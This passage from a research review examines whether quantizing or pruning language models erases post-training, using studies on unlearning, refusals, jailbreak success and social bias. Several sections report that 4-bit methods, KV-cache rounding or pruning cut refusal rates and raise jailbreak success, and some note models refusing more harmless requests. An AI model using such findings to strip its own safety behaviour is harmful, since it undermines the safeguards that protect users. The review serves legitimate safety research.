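For a million weights, this is roughly 10. The two rounded models would share 99.99% of their values, but the update would still stand out from the noise. Yuan and Yuan (2026) derive the same relationship in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* and conclude that small updates spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding.

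The ratio compares the rounded post-trained model with the rounded original only along the direction of the update. Rounding also changes both models' weights in other directions, which can alter their behaviour even if the update is preserved.

The step of 0.268 is also much larger than the steps in most practical methods. It comes from the full range of the model's weights, so a few extreme weights determine it. Practical methods usually give each row or small block of weights its own step. When Yuan and Yuan rounded a Llama-2 model of the same size row by row, the typical step was about 0.01. A step that small would raise the ratio for a million weights to about 55.

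### When small updates do vanish

Yuan and Yuan trace the return of forgotten text to the way popular unlearning programs store weights during training. The programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between storable numbers are wider for larger numbers. Around 0.005, the gap is about 0.00003. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half of that, so the weight rounds back to where it started, and this happens again at every step. Steps this small can only change weights closer to zero than about 0.004, where the gaps are narrower.

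In the program behind the original unlearning experiments, training left 82.9% of the weights unchanged. Mishra and Mehreen found almost the same share, 82.98%, in their model. The weights that did change were all close to zero, and some 4-bit methods round every weight in that region to zero or nearly zero. The calculation's first assumption, that the changed weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, therefore fails. They are clustered in the middle of one interval, where small updates can't move them across a boundary.

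Yuan and Yuan tested this explanation by changing only how the training program rounded the model's weights. They had it round up or down at random, with the odds set so that small steps added up correctly on average. With this change, about 92% of the weights changed during unlearning. After 4-bit rounding, the average recall score was 0.09, compared with 30.2 for ordinary training.

The new version also made the updates about two and a half times as large and caused the models to forget more than they should have. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison using models from earlier in training. Rounding raised recall by 24.9 points after ordinary training and by 2.1 points after the new version. The updates still differed in size by 79%, and they accept that this contributed to the result.

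Larger updates can help unlearning withstand rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, only for the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. For one unlearning method, this reduced recall of the novels after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0.0. Newer unlearning methods are also fairly robust to rounding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), recall of the news articles after 4-bit rounding was 5.8, compared with 46.4 for the original model, also rounded.

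Updates can also vanish if the starting model has already been rounded. Each weight is then already at a storable value, and rounding undoes any change smaller than half the gap to the next one. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a small update to make Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, better at coding tasks, then added it to the released weights. In the 16-bit release, the surviving change was 34% as large as the original update. In NVIDIA's compressed release, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, it was 7% as large, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

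Sandha and colleagues trained a similar update without allowing for rounding, and it lost most of its benefit when they added it to the 16-bit release. Rounding clearly erased training here, but the model returns to NVIDIA's release, which had already been through post-training. The loss also depends heavily on the size of the update. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use eight training examples to restore a model's ability to write Perl, a programming language, after that ability had been removed. The 16-bit version lost 81% of the improvement when the learning rate was very low, but 2% when the rate was ten times higher.

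### Rounding that protects the update

Standard quantization rounds each weight to stay close to its post-trained value, ignoring its value before post-training. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, argue that this favours the older training. In their example, fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 5, which erases the change. Rounding up to 6 would preserve the direction of the change but create a larger error.

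The example works because the original weight is a whole number. If fine-tuning had raised a weight from 5.3 to 5.6, rounding both versions would have increased the difference from 0.3 to 1. Rounding tends to move weights back toward the original model only if the original weights tend to lie on or near storable values.

Their method, delta-aware quantization, takes into account the weights from before fine-tuning. It tries different step sizes and chooses the one that best preserves the direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. One version counts how many changes keep their sign, and another measures the angle between the original update and the rounded one. Yu, Tang and colleagues tested both on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that they had fine-tuned to write dialogue in a distinctive style. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2.

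| Version of the model | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Fine-tuned, standard 8-bit rounding | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Fine-tuned, 8-bit with the smallest rounding error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| Fine-tuned, 8-bit with step sizes chosen to preserve signs | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Standard rounding moved the style score about 42% of the way back to its level before fine-tuning, while general ability rose slightly. Searching for the step size with the smallest error removed almost all of the fine-tuned style. Three searches that aimed to preserve signs scored between 1.571 and 1.718 on style, despite a larger total error than standard rounding. The table shows the best of the three.

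8-bit rounding probably did so much damage here, and so little in the unlearning experiments, because the model's original weights already lay on 8-bit values. DeepSeek had released them in an 8-bit format, and Yu, Tang and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning. When the rounding method searched for the smallest error, it may have found nearly the same 8-bit values again and so returned many weights to what they were before fine-tuning. The team describes the experiment as a pilot with a toy dataset, and it involved only one model. The scores don't show whether the model went back to the original model's typical replies when it lost the style, but the match on both measures in the fourth row makes that likely.

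### When the update survives but behaviour changes

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* measured both how much of the post-training update survived rounding and how the rounded models behaved. It used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model instructed to love pandas wrote sequences of numbers, and training on them made other models more likely to name the panda as their favourite animal. Control models were trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

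The researchers then applied two 4-bit methods, Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ) and NormalFloat (NF4). The two methods' rounding errors differed in overall size by no more than 4%. The table shows the probability of answering "panda" for each of two trained models and the average for the controls.

| Precision | Trained models | Controls | Share of the update preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.1% / 55.8% | 17.3% | 100% |
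| 4-bit, HQQ | 60.9% / 66.9% | 16.9% | 99.8% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 27.9% / 29.5% | 18.1% | 99.4% |

The preserved share measures how much of the update remains along its original direction. The high figures agree with the calculation, but the two methods moved the preference in opposite directions. The weights show that rounding didn't erase the training, but someone who had tried only NF4 might have concluded that it did, because the preference fell about 70% of the way to the controls' level.

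The effect depended on how the errors were arranged. When the researchers shuffled the HQQ errors among neighbouring weights, keeping their size the same, the gap between trained models and controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original size. Random noise of matching size weakened the preference every time, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

A preference that models had learned from text openly praising pandas was much more stable, staying between 50% and 53% under both 4-bit methods in the table. However, those models reached the same strength of preference after 9 training steps, while the subliminal models took 342, so their weight updates also differed in size. The study can't show whether the kind of training text or the size of the update mattered. With only one kind of preference and two trained models of each type, it also can't show how common such swings are in ordinary post-training.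 It does show that behaviour can change even when the weight update stays intact.

### Refusals in quantized models

Some quantized models refuse far fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of models and storage formats. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the effects of rounding. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model.

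Models that lost more refusals also began their replies in more varied ways. This fits the argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects a reply's first few words, since damage to a standard opening could be enough to stop a refusal. But phi-2 had one of the largest drops in refusals, 55 points, and Microsoft released it as a base model without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. It had no safety post-training to lose, so rounding can reduce refusals without making a model fall back on its pretraining.

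Refusals can also fall when the weights are untouched. A model stores intermediate values for earlier tokens in a cache, and engineers sometimes round these values to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of them normally, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% normally, 65.0% at 4 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits, but its rate rose to 76.6% at 3 bits. These changes can't come from erasing the weight update. The refusal rates don't show whether the models gave harmful answers at 2 bits or just stopped making sense.

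*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the most careful test of whether rounding affects refusals differently from random damage. The preregistered study compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. Rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an automated judge. Kaya's own blind labels suggested a larger rise of 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

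In the other test, the models responded to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Rounding reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate from 45.0% to 34.8%. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

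Quantization made Llama less willing to comply, whereas a general pull back towards pretraining should make all models more willing, because base models rarely refuse. Kaya also made copies of the Qwen and Llama models with random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. On average, these changed harmful continuations in Qwen by only 0.4 points and compliance in Llama by −1.1 points. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error appeared to reverse both effects. Neither reversed effect was significant on its own, but each differed clearly from the effect of the real errors. A general weakness in the models' safety training would not produce this pattern, because errors in either direction would then tend to reduce refusals.

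The Qwen result is still compatible with reversion, because rounding increased harmful continuations more than equally large random errors did. However, Kaya didn't test the base models, so it is unclear whether the rounded model's answers resembled theirs. The effect also depended on the rounding method. AWQ produced a similar rise in Qwen, while Q4_K_M produced no significant change in either model.

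## Does pruning remove trained behaviour before pretrained ability?

Rounding can erase a small change from post-training and leave the rest of the weight in place, but pruning removes the whole weight. If post-training raised a weight from 0.230 to 0.236, pruning sets it to zero, which removes the pretrained 0.230 as well as the change. In the simplest methods, the surviving weights keep their full update. Pruning therefore does not directly move weights back to their base values. It could still cause reversion if missing weights damage trained behaviour more than pretrained ability.

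### How engineers choose what to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular newer method, also considers how strong a signal each weight usually receives. It scores each weight as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input *j* to output *i*, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the values that input *j* carries while the model reads some sample text. The lowest-scoring weights go first. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.5, so Wanda would remove the larger weight. A third method, SparseGPT, uses a related score and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

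The damage from pruning depends heavily on the method. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 6.5 to 19.1 with magnitude pruning but only to 7.9 with Wanda or SparseGPT. Using Wanda to remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern called 2:4 that some graphics processors can run faster, raised it to 12.5. This also removes half the weights, but the fixed pattern forces the method to remove some important ones.

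Other methods remove larger parts. Width pruning deletes neurons within each layer, while depth pruning deletes whole layers, often those that change their input least. Unlike skipping layers at run time, depth pruning removes them permanently.

The sample text, called calibration text, affects which weights look important. Chrysostomou and colleagues followed common practice and used 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text. C4 resembles pretraining data much more than conversations with an assistant, so using it probably protects pretrained ability better than trained behaviour. A pruned model could then seem to revert to its pretraining because of the choice of calibration text.

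In *UniComp*, removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT cut its accuracy on school-level maths from 76.8% to 36.9% when the calibration text was C4, but only to 55.0% when it was maths and science questions. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that the choice of calibration text also affected safety. They pruned half the weights of two chat models with Wanda, using either refused harmful requests or ordinary instructions as calibration text. They then tested the models on harmful requests with added strings designed to defeat safety training. These attacks succeeded 9% of the time on the intact Llama-2, 13% after pruning with the refused requests and 24% after pruning with ordinary instructions. For Llama-3 the figures were 1%, 4% and 13%.

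### Refusal in pruned models

When Chhabra and Khalili made harmful requests without added strings, the pruning method made more difference than the amount of pruning. Llama-2 failed to refuse 16% of 100 requests when intact, 17% after Wanda removed half its weights, and 60% after magnitude pruning removed the same share. The 60% figure may overstate the loss of safety training, because the test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. Some of those replies may have been nonsense, since magnitude pruning had nearly tripled this model's perplexity in the other study. Chhabra and Khalili also found that refusals in every pruned model still depended on a single internal signal, as they had before pruning, so the trained mechanism had evidently survived in some form.

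Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, removed 30% of the input channels in selected parts of a Llama-2 chat model and gave it disguised harmful requests. The model refused 38% of the requests when a standard method chose the channels and 32% when the channels were chosen at random, so the standard method protected refusals only slightly better than random removal. With a method designed to preserve safety, it refused 57%. They also warn that heavily pruned models may score as less toxic because their text has become flat and incoherent.

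*UniComp* measured knowledge, instruction following and safety in the same pruned models. The table shows each model's scores with half its weights removed, as a percentage of the intact model's scores. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 83.7 | 73.0 (52.1–93.8) | 100.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 85.5 | 88.3 (64.8–111.7) | 100.9 |
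| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 61.1 | 43.5 (28.2–58.8) | 95.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 90.4 | 84.4 (62.5–106.4) | 76.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 93.4 | 68.9 (49.5–88.3) | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda 2:4 | 82.8 | 71.1 (51.4–90.8) | 89.3 |

Instruction following usually fell further than knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts. But the instruction test had only 300 prompts, and the intact models passed fewer than a third of them, so the intervals are wide. The interval for instruction following excludes the knowledge score in only two of the six rows.

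The knowledge scores also overstate what the pruned models know, because the tests are multiple choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On one test with four options, Wanda reduced Llama's accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score. Guessing would earn 25%, and after subtracting that from both scores, the pruned model's score is about 43% of the original. With that correction, Llama's loss of knowledge looks at least as serious as its loss of instruction following.

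The safety scores are harder to interpret. Llama's overall scores hardly changed, but they combine several tests whose results moved in different directions. After Wanda pruning, Llama refused fewer requests for misuse (77.9%, down from 87.0%) and did better on a test of needless refusals (61.5, up from 57.0). Both changes would follow if the model had become less inclined to refuse, which would fit a return to the base model. However, its resistance to jailbreak prompts rose slightly, which would not fit such a return.

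Nearly all of Qwen's decline came from jailbreak prompts, where its score fell from 87.0 to 35.0 with either method. Under the more damaging 2:4 pattern, the score was 81.9. If damage were breaking a safety mechanism, more damage should lower the score further, so the measurement may be at fault. When people checked 13 of the automated verdicts on jailbreak replies, they agreed with only 8. Some scores are also identical to two decimal places across different compressed models, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

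### Trained skills break both first and last

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning did not remove post-training skills as a group before pretrained knowledge. That order would be expected if trained behaviour were generally more fragile. The researchers deleted whole layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested six abilities. They removed from 12.5% of layers in Llama and OLMo to 25% in Qwen, aiming for damage that was serious but still measurable.

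Function calling, in which a model writes a command for a software tool, kept at most 5% of its original score, and maths kept at most 7%. After correction for guessing, instruction following and safety were on average the least damaged of the six areas tested, followed by knowledge. Function calling and refusal both depend heavily on post-training, yet function calling was the first to fail and refusal was among the last.

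How easily pruning breaks a behaviour may depend more on the form of the answer. A single wrong token can ruin a command or a calculation, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways. After pruning, Llama produced readable commands for only 6% of the function-calling prompts, so most of its failures occurred before its choice of tool could be checked.

Dhoka and colleagues scored safety more carefully than most. They averaged the share of unsafe requests that a model refused and the share of harmless ones that it answered. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores 50%, which becomes zero after the correction for guessing. The knowledge results are less reliable, since the intact Llama and OLMo models scored only 7 and 11 points above guessing.

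*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models also repeat themselves and fail to commit to a final answer, sometimes after reaching the correct one. This is a loss of trained behaviour, since reasoning training normally teaches a model to finish. It isn't necessarily a return to the base model, because a base model may solve the problem badly but still stop. *UniComp* found that the effect of pruning also depends on model size. Wanda pruning reduced the smallest Qwen-3 model's accuracy on school-level maths from 41.3% to 4.8%, but the 14-billion-parameter version only fell from 89.3% to 79.0%. Results from very small models may therefore exaggerate how much pruning would harm larger ones.

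### What pruning does to a base model

*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) provides some of the missing results for pruned base models, using two small Llama-3.2 models. The 1-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 10.4% to 15.2% after Martra removed 40% of the neurons in the middle of each layer's feed-forward block. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.4% to 13.1% after 10% were removed. Performance on knowledge and maths declined in both models.

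These models had no instruction training, so pruning could not have revealed or removed any. Both started near the bottom of the scale, and a model can satisfy some instructions in such tests, such as a limit on length, by accident. The improvement may have come from shorter or simpler output. It also appeared under only one rule for choosing neurons, and removing just 10% of neurons under any of three other rules wrecked the 1-billion-parameter model. Even so, pruning can evidently change an instruction-following score by several points in a model that has had no post-training.

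### Facts can disappear before use of the prompt

The hypothesis also implies that a weakened model should rely more on what it learned earlier and less on the information in its context. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found the reverse. Jin, Clement and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove increasing shares of the weights from base models with up to 33 billion parameters. For each task, they reported how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

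| Task | Share of weights removable |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with a helpful passage supplied | 50–60% |
| Giving a made-up answer stated in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

In the third task, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts a real fact. A model that fell back on its pretraining would give the real fact instead, but the pruned models kept following the passage long after their recall of facts had started to decline. OPT-30B even improved by 9.7% on this task.

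To test whether the rule-learning tasks survived pruning only because they were easy, Jin and colleagues made one so hard that the models could barely learn it. It still withstood heavy pruning. They found the same pattern in smaller models trained from scratch, which recalled fewer facts than larger models but used supplied passages nearly as well. They suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while learning from a prompt may need only a small set of weights that works for any task.

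The experiment used base models, so it doesn't test whether pruning removes post-trained behaviour first. *UniComp* provides a similar comparison in instruction-tuned models. One group of its tests measures how well a model answers from its internal knowledge, and another measures how well it checks claims against outside evidence. The table shows the average scores with half the weights removed.

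| Type of test | Llama intact | Wanda | SparseGPT | Qwen intact | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | 51.8 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 58.0 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Outside evidence | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

Pruning again harmed recall but not the use of evidence. *UniComp* still concludes that compression largely preserves factual knowledge, because its main knowledge tests are multiple choice. Pruning seems to harm a model's ability to recognise the right answer in a list less than its ability to produce it unaided. When Llama was pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its scores fell to 13.0 and 50.4, so heavier damage did affect both recall and the use of evidence.

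*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested a more specific kind of recall, reproducing training text word for word. It removed attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, from base models such as GPT-2-XL. Removing heads that weren't needed for a language benchmark greatly reduced verbatim recall and left the benchmark score intact. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recall further, but GPT-2-XL's perplexity then rose from 10 to 147. Memories of particular passages can therefore be more fragile than general language ability, even though pretraining produces both.

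### Pruned summarizers invent less

Summarization can also test whether pruned models fall back on their pretraining. An intact model sometimes hallucinates, meaning it adds details that aren't in the source. In one example from Chrysostomou and colleagues, a model wrote that a boxer from Bolton was born in Boston. If pruning makes models rely more on pretraining, pruned models should hallucinate more.

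Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned half the weights of five instruction-tuned models and compared their summaries with those of the intact models. By automatic measures, the pruned models hallucinated significantly less in 284 of 300 comparisons. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each summary found more hallucination in the intact Llama-2-7B's summary in 31 of 100 pairs, and in the pruned version's in 14. For Mistral-7B, the counts were 12 and 10.

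The pruned models also shared more wording with the source document, which suggests that they copied more. Chrysostomou and colleagues propose that pruning removes stored facts and so forces the model to use the document. This agrees with the results on recall, but the summaries weren't better overall. Readers more often found that the pruned Llama model repeated itself (9 pairs, against none for the intact one) or left out important information (18 against 5), and a summary that contains less has fewer chances to include invented details.

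The closest later test, in *UniComp*, used labelled examples of hallucination instead of checking summaries the models wrote. On the summarization examples, Llama scored 47 before pruning, 47 after Wanda and 59 after SparseGPT. Qwen scored 51 before pruning, 61 after Wanda and 58 after SparseGPT. These scores are consistent with the earlier finding but add little to it because there were so few examples.

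### When pruning makes a model safer

Moderate pruning can also increase refusals. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to remove 10, 20 or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three chat models. They put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts. Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna refused more often with up to 20% removed, and Llama-2's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5%. With 30% removed, Llama-2 refused less often than it had before pruning. Mistral's refusal rate hardly changed at any pruning level.

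Incoherent answers don't explain this. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful attacks, so only a real refusal could improve the score, and general benchmark results stayed nearly flat. They think pruning made the models less distracted by the elaborate stories in jailbreak prompts. Whatever the reason, if pruning steadily pushed models back towards pretraining, refusals should have fallen from the start. The decline at 30% is consistent with both reversion and ordinary damage.

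Newer work uses pruning to make models safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B, choosing those that contributed to unsafe answers. Unsafe output fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. The paper reports similar reductions in unsafe output for Qwen, Gemma and Llama-3 models. When Si and colleagues removed the same share of weights in a single pass spread evenly across the model, its score for general usefulness dropped from 8.07 to 2.70.

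These experiments don't test the hypothesis, because the researchers chose which weights to remove based on their effect on a particular behaviour. Safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights, so targeted removal can strengthen or weaken it without showing what general damage would do. Testing whether a weakened model tends to revert requires damage chosen without regard to the behaviour under study. Random removal meets this condition, and Wanda and SparseGPT mostly do too, as long as the calibration text doesn't favour one kind of behaviour.

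*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between targeted and random pruning. Removing at most about 0.001% of the weights, chosen for their role in harmful answers, sharply reduced harmful output even when jailbreaks had bypassed the models' refusals. Removing a comparable random set had no such effect. Orgad and colleagues also pruned base and post-trained versions of several models, and found they could reduce harmful output with less damage to general ability in the post-trained versions. They infer that safety training reorganises how a model produces harmful answers as well as teaching it to refuse. If so, post-training changes more than the opening words of a reply, which makes it less obvious that general damage would remove its effects first.

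### What the four-cell design still lacks

Orgad and colleagues come close to the four-cell design, but they used targeted damage. Martra evaluated both base and instruction-tuned models, but the main results are for the base versions and the benchmarks don't cover refusals. The other studies leave out at least one row of the design. Chhabra and Khalili, Dhoka and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues, and Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned only post-trained models. Jin and colleagues and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* used only base models. *UniComp* covers base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but its results for pruned base models are perplexity scores, which don't measure refusals or instruction following.

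Combining the two groups doesn't fill the gap, because they used different models, tests and pruning methods. None of the refusal studies compared the answers that replaced lost refusals with the base model's answers to the same requests. The OLMo models would suit such an experiment, since their developers have released versions from each stage of training. Researchers could prune the base and final versions with the same general method, then repeat the test with calibration text from conversations.

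## Do compressed models show more social bias?

In the load experiments, psychologists tested whether people judged others more by stereotype when they were busy. The nearest machine equivalent is to compress a model and test it for social bias, meaning stereotyped or unequal treatment of people according to their sex, race, religion or other group. Models learn such bias from pretraining text, but a rise in bias after compression counts as reversion only if post-training had reduced the bias and the model hasn't simply become worse at the test.

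### Sentences, questions, free text and dialects

The CrowS-Pairs test contains pairs of sentences that differ by only a few words, where one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. StereoSet is similar but adds an unrelated option, and a model that often picks it has lost some of its ability to model language. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, warn that some items in both tests don't reflect widely shared stereotypes.

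Other tests ask questions that the text doesn't answer. In one item from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined", which is correct. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer. UnQover also asks questions that can't be answered from the text, such as whether a Christian or a Hindu man had a reputation for being civilized.

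Researchers also give models prompts about social groups and run the resulting text through a classifier that detects toxic or disrespectful language. To test for dialect bias, they compare a model's perplexity on African American English and on white-aligned English.

### How guessing changes a bias score

Suppose a researcher asks several models 100 questions like the one about the grandfather. The signed score in the table is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones. On BBQ, a positive score means answers lean towards stereotypes, and a negative score means they lean against them (*Fairness Mediator*, 2025).

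| Invented model | Grandfather (stereotyped) | Grandson | Can't be determined | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 90 | 4 |
| Cautious, then damaged | 21 | 9 | 70 | 12 |
| Guessing at random | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |

If damage reduces the biased model to guessing, its stereotyped answers fall from 60 to 33 and its signed score falls to zero. It looks much fairer only because it no longer uses the question. If the cautious model starts guessing, its stereotyped answers rise from 7 to 33, so it looks more biased by that count even though it no longer favours either man.

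The third row shows a subtler problem. The damaged model's signed score triples because it names someone three times as often, but 70% of the people it names fit the stereotype, the same share as before the damage. As in process dissociation, control has weakened while the underlying tendency has stayed the same.

Some studies score these questions even more crudely. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) treats any answer other than "unknown" as a direct measure of stereotypical reasoning. A model guessing at random would be counted as reasoning from stereotypes two thirds of the time, even though half of those answers would contradict the stereotype.

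### A base model and its post-trained version, both compressed

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, came closest to the four-cell design. They compressed Llama-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with Tülu-2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2. Four pruning methods removed 10–60% of the weights, or half of them in a fixed pattern such as 2:4. Three quantization methods stored the weights at 8 or 4 bits. This produced 35 compressed versions of each model.

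The table shows some results for the larger models. Toxicity is the share of replies that a classifier marked as toxic when the prompts were designed to provoke hate speech about 13 groups. Negative regard is the share of replies that another classifier marked as disrespectful, averaged here over 12 categories such as religion and body type.

| Version | Toxicity: base / post-trained | Negative regard: base / post-trained |
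|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9.4% / 0.1% | 25.1% / 3.0% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 7.7% / 0.2% | 24.8% / 2.9% |
| Wanda, half removed | 10.2% / 0.1% | 23.5% / 4.6% |
| Wanda 2:4, half removed | 9.8% / 0.4% | 17.6% / 17.0% |
| SparseGPT 2:4, half removed | 10.7% / 0.2% | 18.8% / 6.9% |
| Magnitude, 60% removed | 3.3% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 17.6% |

Post-training had greatly reduced both toxicity and negative regard, so these measures can detect reversion. Even the most toxic of the 35 compressed versions of the post-trained model produced toxic text only 0.76% of the time, about 7% of the way back to the base model's rate. Quantization also left negative regard almost unchanged.

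Heavy pruning had a very different effect on negative regard. Under Wanda's 2:4 pattern, the post-trained model's rate rose more than 60% of the way back to the intact base model's, ending level with the pruned base model's. The same pruning lowered the base model's rate, so pruning doesn't make every model more disrespectful. Xu and colleagues note that classifiers often mark broken text as harmless, which would explain why the base model's rate fell but not why the post-trained model's rose.

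This is some of the better evidence for reversion under pruning, though it has gaps. The two models may have reached a similar level for different reasons, as the trained and novice players may have done in the shooting experiment. The same pruned model also stayed far less toxic than its base model, so it can't have reverted completely. The post-trained model received its prompts in a chat template while the base model received plain text, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing the replies would show whether the pruned model's disrespectful text resembled the base model's.

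Bias in answering questions can't be evidence that these models revert to their pretraining, because post-training hadn't reduced it. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the 13-billion-parameter base and post-trained models both had a bias score of 0.27. On UnQover, where scores run from 0 to 1, post-training raised bias about gender and occupations from 0.770 to 0.814 and changed the other three categories by no more than 0.012. On questions where the text settled the answer, heavier pruning made both models less accurate and more biased. The post-trained model's rise in bias can't be a return to an earlier, more biased state, because its base model was no more biased before pruning.

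The dialect results are similar. The larger base model had a perplexity of 27.4 on tweets in African American English and 19.0 on white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 1.44. For the post-trained model the ratio was 1.47. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, both models predicted both dialects less well, but the ratios barely changed, to 1.45 and 1.49. Cruder pruning can widen the gap. When magnitude pruning removed half the weights of the smaller base model, its perplexity rose to 380 on African American English and 122 on white-aligned English, a ratio of 3.1. Lost post-training can't explain that gap, because the model had never been post-trained.

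Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of pruning and post-training matters. When they pruned half the weights of the smaller Llama-2 and then trained it on instructions, it scored 5.0–5.3 out of 10 on a test of instruction following. Models that were trained first and then pruned scored 2.1–4.1, and the unpruned model scored 5.9. A network with half its weights removed can evidently still learn most of what instruction tuning teaches. Pruning after training therefore seems to do harm by disrupting weights that training had tuned to work together, rather than by leaving too little capacity for the trained behaviour.

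Matched comparisons like this are rare. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) has a table of earlier work that lists only one other study, by Hong and colleagues in 2024, that quantized both base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2. According to Hua and colleagues, that study found that quantization had no effect on toxicity or on bias in predicting people's incomes.

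### Weaker preferences and worse answers

Gonçalves and Strubell found that compression mostly weakened stereotypes in models that have had only pretraining. If compression brought out pretraining associations in general, it should have strengthened those stereotypes. Their tests covered BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in missing words, and the Pythia family of base models. Storing RoBERTa Base at 8 bits lowered its preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs from 60.2% to 53.6% for gender, from 63.6% to 58.5% for race and from 61.0% to 49.5% for religion. There were exceptions, such as BERT Large, whose score for race rose from 60.4% to 63.1%.

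In the Pythia models, bias and language ability rose together as models got larger and as pretraining went on. Compression may therefore weaken stereotypes along with everything else the model has learned. Gonçalves and Strubell describe the effect as regularization, which usually means preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely.

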